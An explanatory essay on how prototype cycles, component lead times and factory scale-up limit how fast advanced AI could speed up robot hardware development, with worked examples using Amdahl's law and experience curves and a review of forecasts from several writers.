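# Prototyping Cycles and Component Lead Times as Limits on AI-Accelerated Robotics

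## How a robot is developed, and where the time goes

Engineers improve robots partly by building and testing them. They design a robot or part of one, buy or make the components, assemble them, test the result until something falls short, and decide what to change. One such round is a prototype cycle. A hardware generation, meaning a version of a robot with a substantially new body, usually takes several cycles. A programmer can rewrite a robot's software and test it the same day, but engineers have to wait for a new gearbox to be made and delivered before they can test it.

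Forecasts about robots depend partly on this difference. Sceptics of fast progress argue that rounds of making and testing will determine how fast robots improve, even if very capable AI does the design work. Others reply that engineers can shorten the rounds, run several at once, replace some with prediction, or skip them where existing hardware is good enough. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly what goes into a robot and how its makers spend their time.

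### What is in a joint

An actuator is the unit that moves a robot's joint. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that actuators make up 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, and that the body alone has 20 to 40 of them. Hands can add many more. The third generation of Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands.

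An actuator starts with an electric motor. Robot designers often use a frameless motor, which has a fixed ring and a spinning rotor but no case, so that they can build it into the joint's own housing. *Building Humanoid Robots* (2023), a white paper from the motor manufacturer Kollmorgen, lists a series in seven diameters with three lengths of each, sized to fit standard gears.

A motor spins fast with little torque, but a joint needs to turn slowly with a lot of torque, so a precision gearbox called a reducer sits between them. With a ratio of N to 1, the joint turns N times more slowly than the motor and, ignoring friction, with N times the torque. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) describes three main types. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, are used in load-bearing joints such as the thighs. Cycloidal reducers, in which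 a lobed disc wobbles inside a ring, are common in elbows. Strain wave reducers (also called harmonic drives), in which a thin toothed cup flexes against a rigid ring, are compact enough for wrists and fingers.

The inertia of the motor's rotor, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio, so an 80:1 gear multiplies it by 6,400 and a 5:1 gear by only 25. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used low ratios for a two-armed robot that throws, catches and bats baseballs, because an arm that feels heavy on contact knocks a light object away. The low ratios reduce holding strength, so the arms cannot hold more than 2 kilograms at full stretch for long.

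Some joints use straight-line motion instead. A screw mechanism turns the motor's rotation into a push or a pull, and planetary roller screws carry the heaviest loads. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024) describes a humanoid whose designers preferred linear actuators, citing greater stiffness and shock resistance than joints built on strain wave gears. However, Kollmorgen, which sells motors made to fit strain wave gears, lists resilience to impacts among the gears' advantages.

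The remaining parts measure and control. *A Unified Multimodal Interface for the RELAX High-Payload Collaborative Robot* (Muratore, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2023) lists them in full for an arm that carries 14 kilograms. One encoder measures the angle of the motor shaft, and another measures the angle of the gear's output side. There is also a torque sensor, which measures how hard the joint is turning, a brake, and two temperature sensors that monitor the windings and the electronics. The drive electronics, or controller, regulate the current through the motor. AthenaZero has no torque sensors because its gears have so little friction that the motor current gives a good enough estimate of torque. A designer who later switched to a high-ratio gearbox might therefore need to order a torque sensor as well as a different motor and a new housing, each as a separate order.

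### Catalogue parts and custom parts

How much of this a team can buy ready-made varies widely. *AGILOped* (2025) describes a research humanoid in which every joint uses the same purchased module, with motor, planetary gear, encoder and controller in one case. At the other extreme, *Design of a 3-DOF Hopping Robot with an Optimized Gearbox* (2025) describes a robot with custom motors, gearboxes and motor drivers, designed to provide the desired torque and speed in the available space.

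Most projects mix the two. For *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite*, Chi, Liao and colleagues (2025) bought drone motors, drivers, encoders and bearings from online shops and printed the cycloidal gearbox and housing in plastic. The parts for one of the larger joints cost $188 in the United States, including $4 for the printed pieces. Kollmorgen warns against drone motors because, it says, they cannot deliver steady torque over the range of speeds a humanoid's limbs need. The Berkeley robot did walk on them, using about 30 per cent of its actuators' torque limit, but it weighs 16 kilograms and stands 0.8 metres tall, which makes it much easier to move than a full-sized humanoid.

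Using off-the-shelf parts can reduce a robot's performance. Morgan and colleagues built their own joints around catalogue motors that could take 130 amperes at peak, but the off-the-shelf drivers they used could supply only 70. This limited the force of the robot's throws. They accepted the limit, along with some untidy cabling and friction in the hands, so that they could revise the hardware faster.

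Companies that want to sell humanoids have mostly used custom actuators, while buying much of their computing hardware. McKinsey finds no equivalent of an "engine supplier" for humanoid joints. Tesla designs the motors and gearboxes for Optimus, and Agility Robotics started with off-the-shelf motors for its robot Digit but had to modify them heavily. That may be changing. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported that the German parts maker Schaeffler is supplying Hexagon Robotics with complete rotary joints for shoulders and elbows, and Boston Dynamics has named the car-parts firm Hyundai Mobis as the actuator supplier for its Atlas humanoid. McKinsey describes partnerships of this kind as joint development of new parts, so robot makers are still some way from being able to order these parts from a catalogue.

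### One prototype cycle

Design begins with what each joint has to do. Kollmorgen advises settling torque, speed, weight and space first, then choosing the gearbox, and only then the motor. Design produces drawings for the custom parts and a list of the other parts to buy.

Then the team orders the parts. A catalogue part in stock needs little more than packing and shipping. For a custom part, a workshop has to quote a price, obtain the material, schedule machine time, cut the part and inspect it. If the part needs a mould or die, known as tooling, someone has to make that first.

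Developers assemble a robot from small units into larger ones. Muratore and colleagues made, assembled and calibrated their arm's actuators one by one, joined them into two-joint modules, built the arm from the modules and mounted it on a wheeled base.

Testing follows much the same order. Chi and colleagues put single actuators on a stand and measured their efficiency and stiffness. They then had one actuator lift a pendulum repeatedly for 60 hours, pausing to check wear on the plastic gears. The play between the gear teeth grew but stayed within limits they thought acceptable. They also compared six actuators from two printers to see whether the copies matched, and had the whole robot walk. Tests can also reveal problems that no drawing showed. AthenaZero, for example, sometimes dropped fast balls because they bounced off the palm before the fingers could close. Developers use findings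 like this to decide what to work on in the next round. A firm preparing for mass production adds several staged validation builds after the last working prototype.

People in the industry use the word "cycle" for different lengths of time. For *Why Lead Time and Cost (Not Capability) Are Holding Robotics Back*, Steiner (2026) interviewed Ethan Wicko, the founder of a start-up that prints robot grippers, who complained of hardware cycles "on the order of weeks". Wicko is selling a solution to this problem, but the figure is plausible for a gripper. Oitzman (2026), in *Humanoid takes seven-month path to HMND 01 Alpha*, uses the word for the whole process from concept to working robot, which the London start-up Humanoid completed in seven months, compared with the traditional 18 to 24. A claim that AI will halve "the cycle" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which period it means.

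### Lead time, touch time and the critical path

Lead time is the time from placing an order to receiving the part. Touch time is the portion of lead time when a person or a machine is working on the part, and the rest is waiting. In *Beyond Lean*, Suri (2011) followed typical orders through a factory in the American Midwest. They took 34 days: 5 in order entry, 12 in fabrication, 9 in assembly and 8 in packing and shipping. People worked on each order for less than 20 hours, or under two and a half working days. Over hundreds of projects with manufacturers, Suri found that touch time was typically less than 5 per cent of lead time.

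Jobs wait because managers control costs by keeping every machine and worker busy. Each new job therefore joins a queue, and a job that passes through many departments queues many times. Suri's evidence comes from firms that had joined a programme for cutting lead times, not from robot makers in particular, so waiting may well take up a smaller share of the time elsewhere. But factories can reduce it. Suri, de Treville and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Strategic Demand Variability*, report that Provan, a Belgian metalworking supplier, reorganised its shop floor, kept spare capacity at the bottlenecks and cut the lead time on a major product line from about four weeks to three days.

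Since many parts are on order at once, adding up their lead times would overstate the delay. The total time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. Chi and colleagues report that most purchased parts for the Berkeley robot arrive within a week, that the custom parts take up to a week to print, and that assembly takes about three days. A builder who orders and prints at the same time has a robot in about ten days. A printer twice as fast would not shorten that if the motors still took a week to arrive. Suri and colleagues similarly exclude parts that a factory regularly keeps in stock from their calculation, because nobody has to wait for them to be made.

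Latency, the time one round takes from start to finish, is different from throughput, the number of robots made in a year. Denain and Rivière are mostly concerned with throughput. They estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that the world's supply of reducers would allow roughly 500,000 a year. The latency they consider is the wait for new factories, which is at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. A company that doubles its output gets twice as many copies of its current design. It may learn of faults sooner with more machines in use, but it still has to draw, order, assemble and test the redesigned part.

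### A worked example

Suppose a prototype cycle takes 16 weeks, its four stages run one after another, and a team needs six cycles to develop a good robot. These figures are illustrative.

| | Today | AI removes design time | Parts and testing also speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 weeks | 0 | 0 |
| Parts | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Assembly | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
| Testing | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
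| One cycle | 16 weeks | 12 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| Speed-up | – | 1.33 times | about 3.6 times |
| Six cycles | 96 weeks | 72 weeks | 27 weeks |

Even an AI that designs instantly and without charge makes the cycle only a third faster, because design took up only a quarter of it. The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who put forward the argument in 1967 about computers. If a fraction p of the total time becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the overall speed-up is

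S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p, the share of development time spent on design, is 4/16, or 0.25. As the design speedup s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the overall speedup S approaches 1/0.75, or 1.33. Making design ten times faster would already give an overall speedup of 1.29, so further improvement in the AI designer would add little.

The law also applies within each stage. In Suri's factory, cutting fabrication labour from 12 hours to 9 would have saved a quarter of the labour but only three hours of the 34 days. If touch time were 5 per cent of the eight weeks for parts in the example, it would be two working days out of forty. Faster machine tools could then save at most two days, and nearly all of the reduction from eight weeks to two would have to come from less waiting. Once parts and testing are faster, the week of assembly accounts for 22 per cent of the cycle,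 up from 6 per cent.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, which makes its use in robotics contentious. A team with better predictions might need three cycles instead of six. At the old 16 weeks per cycle, those three cycles would take 48 weeks rather than 96, which saves more time than instant design would. If each cycle took 4.5 weeks, the three would take 13.5 weeks, about seven times faster than the original 96. If a robot already on sale can do the job with better software, no new hardware cycles are needed.

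So the parties can accept the same arithmetic and still disagree widely about the pace of robotics. They have different estimates of how long a real cycle lasts and how many cycles a good robot takes. They also disagree about which parts of the waiting, making and testing a capable AI could shorten, and which parts engineers could skip.

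## The view that physical cycles set the pace

People who expect physical cycles to limit robotics make claims of different strength. The weak claim is that making and testing hardware takes time that AI cannot remove, so robots will improve more slowly than software. The strong claim is that these cycles will hold progress in robotics near today's rate, however capable AI becomes. If robots improved ten times faster than they do today while AI software improved a hundred times faster, the weak claim would be right and the strong one wrong. Writers on the subject sometimes imply the strong claim, but nearly all argue only for the weak one.

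Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the weak claim in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and argued that the speed of the outside world would still limit them. Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time, and Amodei wrote that the same is true of hardware and materials science. Many experiments also have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. A large project may therefore have an "irreducible minimum" length that more intelligence cannot shorten. But Amodei found it implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, and expected AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. The essay is mostly about biology and does not estimate how long robot hardware has to take.

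### Why better hardware needs experiments

Jack Wiseman applied the argument to robots in Inference's *And then we get the robots* (2025), a reply to forecasts in which AI automates its own research, rapidly becomes far more capable and soon afterwards produces capable robots. Wiseman accepts that software is much of the problem today. Robots have far less training data than language models, and one way to get more is to have physical robots attempt tasks. Automated researchers could help by inventing better training methods and building better simulations. But they would still have to try the new methods on robots, whereas a company can test a better automated researcher entirely on a computer.

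Wiseman then supposes that AI has solved all of this, with perfectly realistic simulations and the best possible software for today's robots. The robots still could not do everything people can, because their hands are too weak and have too little sense of touch. An average man can lift 20 kilograms or more in each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow Dexterous Hand only 4. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one hand from the Chinese robot maker Unitree has 94 tactile sensors.

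These comparisons matter most if robots are to do every physical job, which is the standard Wiseman uses. A warehouse robot may not need a 20-kilogram grip or thousands of sensors. Wiseman agrees that better software for existing robots would let them do some useful work. One reader replied that a very capable AI should at least match a person operating a robot by remote control.

Wiseman draws examples of the hardware still to be invented from ARIA's *Robot Dexterity* programme, which the British research agency launched in 2024 and now backs with £94 million. Three of its projects are about touch. One group has developed a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it, and plans to combine it with strain and temperature sensors in an artificial skin. A second detects force on a conducting surface from changes in voltage, and a third uses changes in magnetic fields.

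Other groups are looking for alternatives to the usual motor and gearbox. Wiseman says motors with gearboxes give too little torque for their weight, react slowly, have high inertia and work badly when made very small, which is a problem for fingers. One group stacks layers of liquid droplets and electrodes, so that an electric current squeezes the droplets and the stack grips. Another is developing a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle when current runs through it, but so far only at very high voltage. Other projects aim to use fewer gearboxes. One replaces the gearbox with an arrangement of magnets, and another would use clutches to let several joints share the power from a single gearbox.

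Wiseman thinks AI would help with much of this work. It could search for promising materials, model how they behave, and propose a layout for the sensors in an artificial skin, weighing the wiring against flexibility and cost. But the models need measurements from real samples for training and to narrow the search, and simulation is an imperfect substitute for seeing how a skin holds up under a month of intense use. If a skin fails in its fourth week and the redesigned one needs the same test, the team spends two months on testing, even if AI produced both designs in an afternoon.

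Wiseman concludes that AI should "minimise, but not totally eliminate, iteration cycles", meaning prototype cycles, and that making and testing prototypes then becomes the bottleneck. This is still the weak claim. If AI made design instant in the earlier example and cut the six 16-week cycles to two, but left every other stage unchanged, the team would finish in 24 weeks instead of 96. That is four times faster, even though physical work would take up all of the remaining time. Wiseman thinks the outcome depends mainly on the quality of simulation, because if it became good enough, engineers could design hardware entirely in software.

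The ARIA projects provide stronger evidence that robots need new hardware than that physical cycles take up most of the development time. ARIA expects advances in AI to have a limited effect on dexterity without comparable advances in hardware, though that view is unsurprising from an agency that had decided to fund hardware. One of its projects, on artificial muscles driven by electricity and fluid, is scheduled to last three years, according to *ARIA Robot Dexterity*, a page about the University of Bristol's part in the project. But the Bristol team will work on control software and sensing as well as testing hardware, and the schedule does not show how much of the time will be spent waiting for parts.

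### Whether better robots speed up the next round

The blogger Dynomight replied to Wiseman's essay with a related argument about feedback. If someone invents superintelligent AI, robots would at first be too few, and their hardware not good enough, to replace people in most tasks. People would have to build the factories and do the physical part of the research needed to make better robots. That research would lead to more and better robots, factories, power plants and computers, which would speed up further research. The loop would gradually accelerate until it could run without people. Dynomight expects a substantial delay before that point, because factories and power plants take years to build, and suggests thinking of AI as a multiplier on economic growth in the meantime. A loop that keeps accelerating is incompatible with the strong claim, except perhaps in its early years.

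Praveen Selvaraj and Ville Kuosmanen, the founders of the start-up Safe Robotics, doubt that robotics has such a loop. In SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, they borrow an explanation from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who held that a field moves fast when its work is digital and when its products help create the next generation. Faster chips run the software that engineers use to design the next chips. AI models now write most of the code at Anthropic, including code for training later models. But an Airbus aircraft does not help anyone design the next aircraft, and Selvaraj and Kuosmanen say the same of robots. A robot moves objects, and a better one does not design or train its successor. They allow one small exception, since data from robots in use can train the next control model, though robots collect that data only in real time.

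This is a real difference between robotics and AI research, though they overstate it. A robot that assembles actuators or runs durability tests would help produce its successor without designing anything, and Dynomight's loop relies on this kind of help. An early example is ENPIRE, NVIDIA software that has physical robots run a cycle of autonomous experiments. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, calls it a crude self-improvement loop. Software like this could shorten the testing stage of a prototype cycle, but it would not speed up the delivery of motors.

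Selvaraj and Kuosmanen also describe delays from their own work. A replacement for a burned-out motor can take two weeks to arrive. A research robot has hundreds of moving parts, and all of them have to work at once. If each of n parts works a fraction a of the time, independently of the others, the whole robot works aⁿ of the time. For illustration, a robot with 200 parts would be usable about 82 per cent of the time if each part worked 99.9 per cent of the time, but only 13 per cent if each worked 99 per cent of the time. Testing a new control model on a real robot takes days or weeks, they say, partly because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. Their company is building a fleet of robots on which other teams can run such tests, and hopes to cut the wait to hours. This gives them a commercial reason to emphasise the delay, but also to believe that it can shrink a great deal,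 so they too are making the weak claim.

Even people who expect very fast growth accept that robotics improves more slowly than AI software. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how AI and robots could transform industry, estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. It also accepts that robots making robots is a slower loop than AI improving AI, but disagrees with the sceptics about how much slower.

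### Evidence from other sciences

If physical testing limits what AI can do for research, untested ideas should pile up in laboratories, and there is some evidence that they do. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026), and about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), reports that about 44 per cent also said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. Gamble, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), reports that nearly a quarter named experiments or data collection as their main constraint, and closer to a third did in the physical sciences and engineering.

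This is what Wiseman's argument predicts. AI makes it quicker to think of things to test, but testing does not keep up, so the queue gets longer. The pattern also fits the contrast with mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will speed up fields by different amounts, depending on how far each can remove the delays in checking results.

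The survey is only indirect evidence about robots, however. The respondents worked in many fields, and waiting for a laboratory to test a hypothesis differs somewhat from waiting for a gearbox to build a robot arm. As Hall notes, the scientists came from online panels, which may have over-represented frequent users of AI. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, so some of the backlog may not be worth testing.

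A backlog can also grow while research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with 12 ideas a month and test 10 of them, and now comes up with 40 and tests 15. Its backlog grows by 25 ideas a month instead of 2, but it runs 50 per cent more tests. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 98 per cent of the academics surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. This is weak evidence because it is only an expectation, and it comes from people who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, but neither survey supports the strong claim. A record of how long robot makers' prototype cycles took before and after their engineers began using AI would be more direct evidence.

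### How close anyone comes to the strong claim

*When Bits Hit Atoms* states this view most forcefully. The essay calls the physical world "rate limiting", names hardware iteration times among the causes, and says that wherever a problem touches the physical world, that contact "will always become the bottleneck". This may well be true, but it is a weaker claim than it sounds, because when everything else speeds up, whatever remains becomes the bottleneck, whether it takes ten years or ten days. The essay gives no rate of progress, so it does not establish that the remaining steps are long.

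Timothy Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, comes closer to this view. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he debates Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR about when AI systems could use robots to maintain and expand themselves without human help. Cotra thinks this will probably happen within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Lee expects that even after someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, it will take another 10 to 20 years to have 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

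Lee's main reason is durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If an elbow motor wears out every week, nobody can run the robot at a profit. Lee's example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. Six years earlier, Lee thought they worked well and would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

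It is unclear how much of this delay prototype cycles caused. Lee could not say exactly why Starship had not grown faster, and mentioned low profit margins and the cost of human maintenance as well as the engineering needed for reliability. The engineers also lacked the kind of AI under debate. Lee's 10 to 20 years would not be slow by ordinary standards, since going from 1,000 robots to 100 million in 20 years would require doubling the number about every 14 months. Production also has limits, and Elon Musk has said that Optimus can be made only as fast as the slowest of its 10,000 parts.

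Cotra replies that software is the main reason today's humanoids are not very useful, and that factories already make thousands of bodies that better software could control. Lee partly concedes the point about dexterity, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. Lee's argument therefore depends more on cost and repair than Wiseman's, which depends on hands and touch.

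The strong claim is right only if AI would leave both the length and the number of cycles roughly unchanged. Wiseman expects the number to fall, and Selvaraj and Kuosmanen expect to shorten at least the testing. Durability is the best reason to expect many slow cycles to remain. Wear in an elbow motor may show up only after weeks of running, and the redesigned joint may then run long enough to expose a different fault. Engineers would have to find such faults one after another, and how long that takes depends on how many there are and whether harsher tests can expose them sooner.

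## The view that advanced AI could compress the cycles

Most forecasters who expect robotics to speed up greatly accept that making and testing hardware takes time. But they argue that it now takes far longer than the physical minimum, and that a very capable AI would get much closer to that minimum. Their forecasts are mostly about how fast factories could increase the number of robots, and only indirectly about how fast engineers could improve them.

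### Converting car factories

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd estimates that car factories could make about a billion humanoid robots a year if they converted half their capacity. Car makers produce about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. Half of that weight equals about 840 million humanoids at 80 kilograms each, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years, because car companies switched to planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War.

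If car factories cannot switch to making robots, Todd expects a much slower build-up. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years even if output doubled every year, similar to Lee's 10 to 20 years. Todd guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make the build-up two to ten times faster than anything in the past.

Todd also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Once robots can do physical jobs*, where readers questioned basing the estimate on weight. A humanoid has more motors and joints than a car, so each kilogram needs more machining. One reader suggested doubling the processing per kilogram, and Todd agreed. That would still leave an estimate of about 420 million a year. Shortages of particular inputs could matter more. Todd mentioned a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's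 current lithium output, and a reader pointed out that data centres already strain the supply of rare earths such as neodymium.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave a faster estimate in the same discussion in January 2025. He first imagined a world without superintelligence in which people treated humanoids as the key to winning a war, and guessed that output could grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. He modelled this on wartime aircraft production, which grew about tenfold in its first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. Todd replied that wartime industry never quite kept up tenfold growth for five years, and none of the wartime programmes that Denain and Rivière examined grew even fivefold a year.

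Kokotajlo then considered a superintelligence that absorbs two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics, Ford and SpaceX, along with the designs of current humanoids. Within a week it might produce a plan for refitting existing factories to make slightly improved robots. Carrying out the plan might take six months, after which the factories would make about a million robots a year. Kokotajlo guessed that output would reach a billion a year within roughly a year of superintelligence, and that most of these robots would be substantially more sophisticated than today's.

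The first step is a hundredfold increase in six months. The second would have to be a thousandfold increase in about the same time, and Kokotajlo describes no plan for it. The estimate is explicitly a guess and allows that superintelligence might invent radically faster ways to make things.

Kokotajlo expects such speed because companies facing similar bottlenecks move at very different speeds. SpaceX, for example, seems to move about five times faster than Blue Origin. Elon Musk's companies also have a limited number of employees, who think at human speed and cannot copy themselves. Kokotajlo therefore considers it conservative to assume that superintelligence would outdo Musk by as much as Musk outdoes a typical competitor.

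This is good evidence that a typical company's schedule is not a physical minimum, but weaker evidence about how much faster than the best company anyone could go. If one company takes ten years over a project and another takes two, the physical minimum could be 20 months or two weeks. Suri's finding that orders spend most of their lead time waiting also suggests that typical schedules are longer than they physically need to be.

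### From better-run factories to robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought give a more detailed version of this view in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note published in May 2025. They expect industry to speed up in three stages. First AI directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally very small machines build things faster than large ones can.

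In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this advice would double output per worker, since the best workers in a firm are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average. AI could also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects, which might triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. People leaving office work for manual work might double output again. Multiplying the three gains gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

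A team waiting for one gearbox benefits only if its own order is filled faster, so a tenfold rise in output would not make a prototype cycle ten times shorter. Better organisation could also speed up individual orders, as it did at the Belgian supplier Provan.

The second stage begins when robots can do all the physical work of making more robots and the factories and machines needed to build them. The most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling in this stage would take about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it.

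One estimate starts from 2022, when American manufacturers produced value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that output had been new buildings and equipment, manufacturers would have doubled their stock in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten that to between six months and a year.

The other method starts from how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker might do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks instead of one to two years, at much greater expense. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to a year or less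 because AI would replace the paid office and engineering work that goes into making a robot. They put less weight on this method, and their appendix ends with a more cautious "order of a few years".

### Experience curves

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings themselves to speed up, because goods usually become cheaper as people make more of them. An experience curve describes this relationship. In its simplest form, cost falls by the same fraction r each time total production doubles. If the first cost is C₀, the cost after n doublings is

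C = C₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ.

Todd assumes that costs fall 20 per cent with each doubling, in the middle of a range of 5 to 40 per cent across industries. A $100,000 robot would then cost $80,000 after one doubling, $64,000 after two and about $10,700 after ten, a roughly thousandfold increase in production.

If robots and the machines that make them become twice as easy to produce, the same number of robots can make twice as many new ones in a year, so the growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on how many doublings it takes to halve the cost of robots, so they looked at other sectors. The figure is 1 to 2.5 in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy and about 3 for the whole economy. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

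Suppose there are 100,000 robots, the first doubling takes a year, and costs halve after every three doublings. For simplicity, the growth rate changes only when costs halve.

| Doublings | Time for each | Total time elapsed | Robots at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 months | 3 years | 800,000 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 years | 6.4 million |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 years | 51.2 million |

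Without the experience curve, nine doublings would take nine years. They would take about two years if costs halved after every doubling, and seven years if costs halved after every five doublings. Taken literally, the example gives an infinite number of robots after six years, so something else must eventually limit growth.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate that limit. They note that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and suggest that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill revisit the case for weekly doublings in a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*

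Some commenters on LessWrong thought the forecast in *The Industrial Explosion* was too slow. One objected to treating animals as an upper limit, since evolution need not have found the fastest possible design. Either Davidson or Hadshar, replying for both, agreed but added that fruit flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The author also pointed out that their assumption that people reinvest all output in further growth makes the forecast too fast. People now reinvest about 20 per cent, and if that continued, doublings would take about five times as long.

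Another reader argued that superintelligence should need fewer doublings to halve costs, because it would learn more from each robot. The reply was that this might produce a single large gain without changing the slope of the curve. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, it might reach monthly doublings with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, then improve at the old rate. The two moved closer to agreement, both accepting that AI might keep cutting costs after people no longer could.

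### Whether a long delay limits growth

Even if a mine takes three years to build, that wait does not by itself prevent the number of robots from doubling every year. The argument in the same discussion was that people could start many more mines at once. With yearly doublings, there will be eight times as many robots in three years, so builders need to have seven new mines under construction for every one already working. That takes a larger share of the robots' labour.

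More generally, if a project takes L years and demand doubles every T years, capacity must be 2^(L/T) times as large by the time the project is finished. For a mine that takes three years and demand that doubles yearly, the factor is 8. The reader who raised the objection said that mines take more than a decade to go from exploration to a feasible project, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction and starting production. If the total were 14 years, capacity would have to be about 16,000 times as large, and nobody could start that many mines today. The argument works for delays of a few doubling times but not for much longer ones. Using known deposits would avoid some of the exploration, and the reply raised the question of how much of the rest was bureaucracy or would shrink if robots worked day and night.

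*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates how much delays matter. It uses American data on what 398 sectors buy from one another, how much equipment they need and how fast that equipment wears out. From these data, it finds the fastest rate at which an economy run by robots and AI could reproduce its factories and machines if it reinvested everything and kept today's production methods.

If plants run around the clock except for realistic stoppages, and there are no construction delays, the growth rate is 0.79 a year, a doubling time of about ten and a half months. A two-year delay before buildings become useful reduces the rate to 0.49, a doubling time of about 17 months. Builders commit materials gradually, so the effective delay is only about half the construction time, and a two-year delay corresponds to a four-year building project. Delays slow growth because equipment produces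 nothing while it waits for the rest of the factory, but growth is still very fast by today's standards even with long delays.

Scarce inputs slow growth further. One objection to *The Industrial Explosion* is that if labour became nearly free, land, energy and raw materials would become expensive and limit growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that poorer metal ores would have only a small effect. Energy matters more, since building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Running everything on solar or nuclear electricity would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.50, before allowing for construction delays.

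The economy would double in 1.2 years if mining and energy were costlier and delays averaged one month for equipment and six for buildings. Doubling would take about 2.2 years if people also consumed a plausible share of the output. These rates apply to an economy already concentrated on construction, metals and machinery. The analysis estimates that the United States would need several years to make that shift, so growth would be slower at first.

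Computer chips could also run short. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the reply was again that a larger industry can compensate for longer lead times. This is reasonable for chips that manufacturers already know how to make.

### Copying a design and improving it

Builders can start many mines at once, or many factories that make copies of a finished robot, because they already have the plans. But engineers often need the results from one prototype before they can design the next.

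A company could test a thousand copies of a joint at once, or twenty designs side by side, and might find several faults in the time one test takes. But it could not test a repair for a fault it had not yet found. If each of the six cycles in the earlier example depends on the one before, they take 96 weeks however many factories the company owns. Testing in parallel shortens the total only if it reduces the number of cycles needed.

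*The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that the number of robots could grow quickly even if construction times are long. Because it assumes that production methods do not improve, it is not evidence that robots would improve quickly.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, the number of robots doubles faster over time only if robots become easier to make. After four and a half years in the worked example, the number doubles every 13 weeks, which is less than one 16-week prototype cycle. Factories would make each new batch before engineers had finished testing changes based on the last one. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which Davidson and Hadshar cite as examples of fast growth, doubled only about every two years, leaving time for several rounds of redesign between doublings. Past experience curves may therefore overstate how much costs would fall when doublings take weeks.

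Some savings, such as those from larger factories or better scheduling, need no new robot design, so costs could keep falling while redesign lagged. Davidson and Hadshar also assume that research grows with the number of robots, which would allow more experiments at once. If AI shortened prototype cycles to the 4.5 weeks of the earlier example, nearly three would fit into each 13-week doubling, but the forecast would then depend on shorter cycles as well as more factories.

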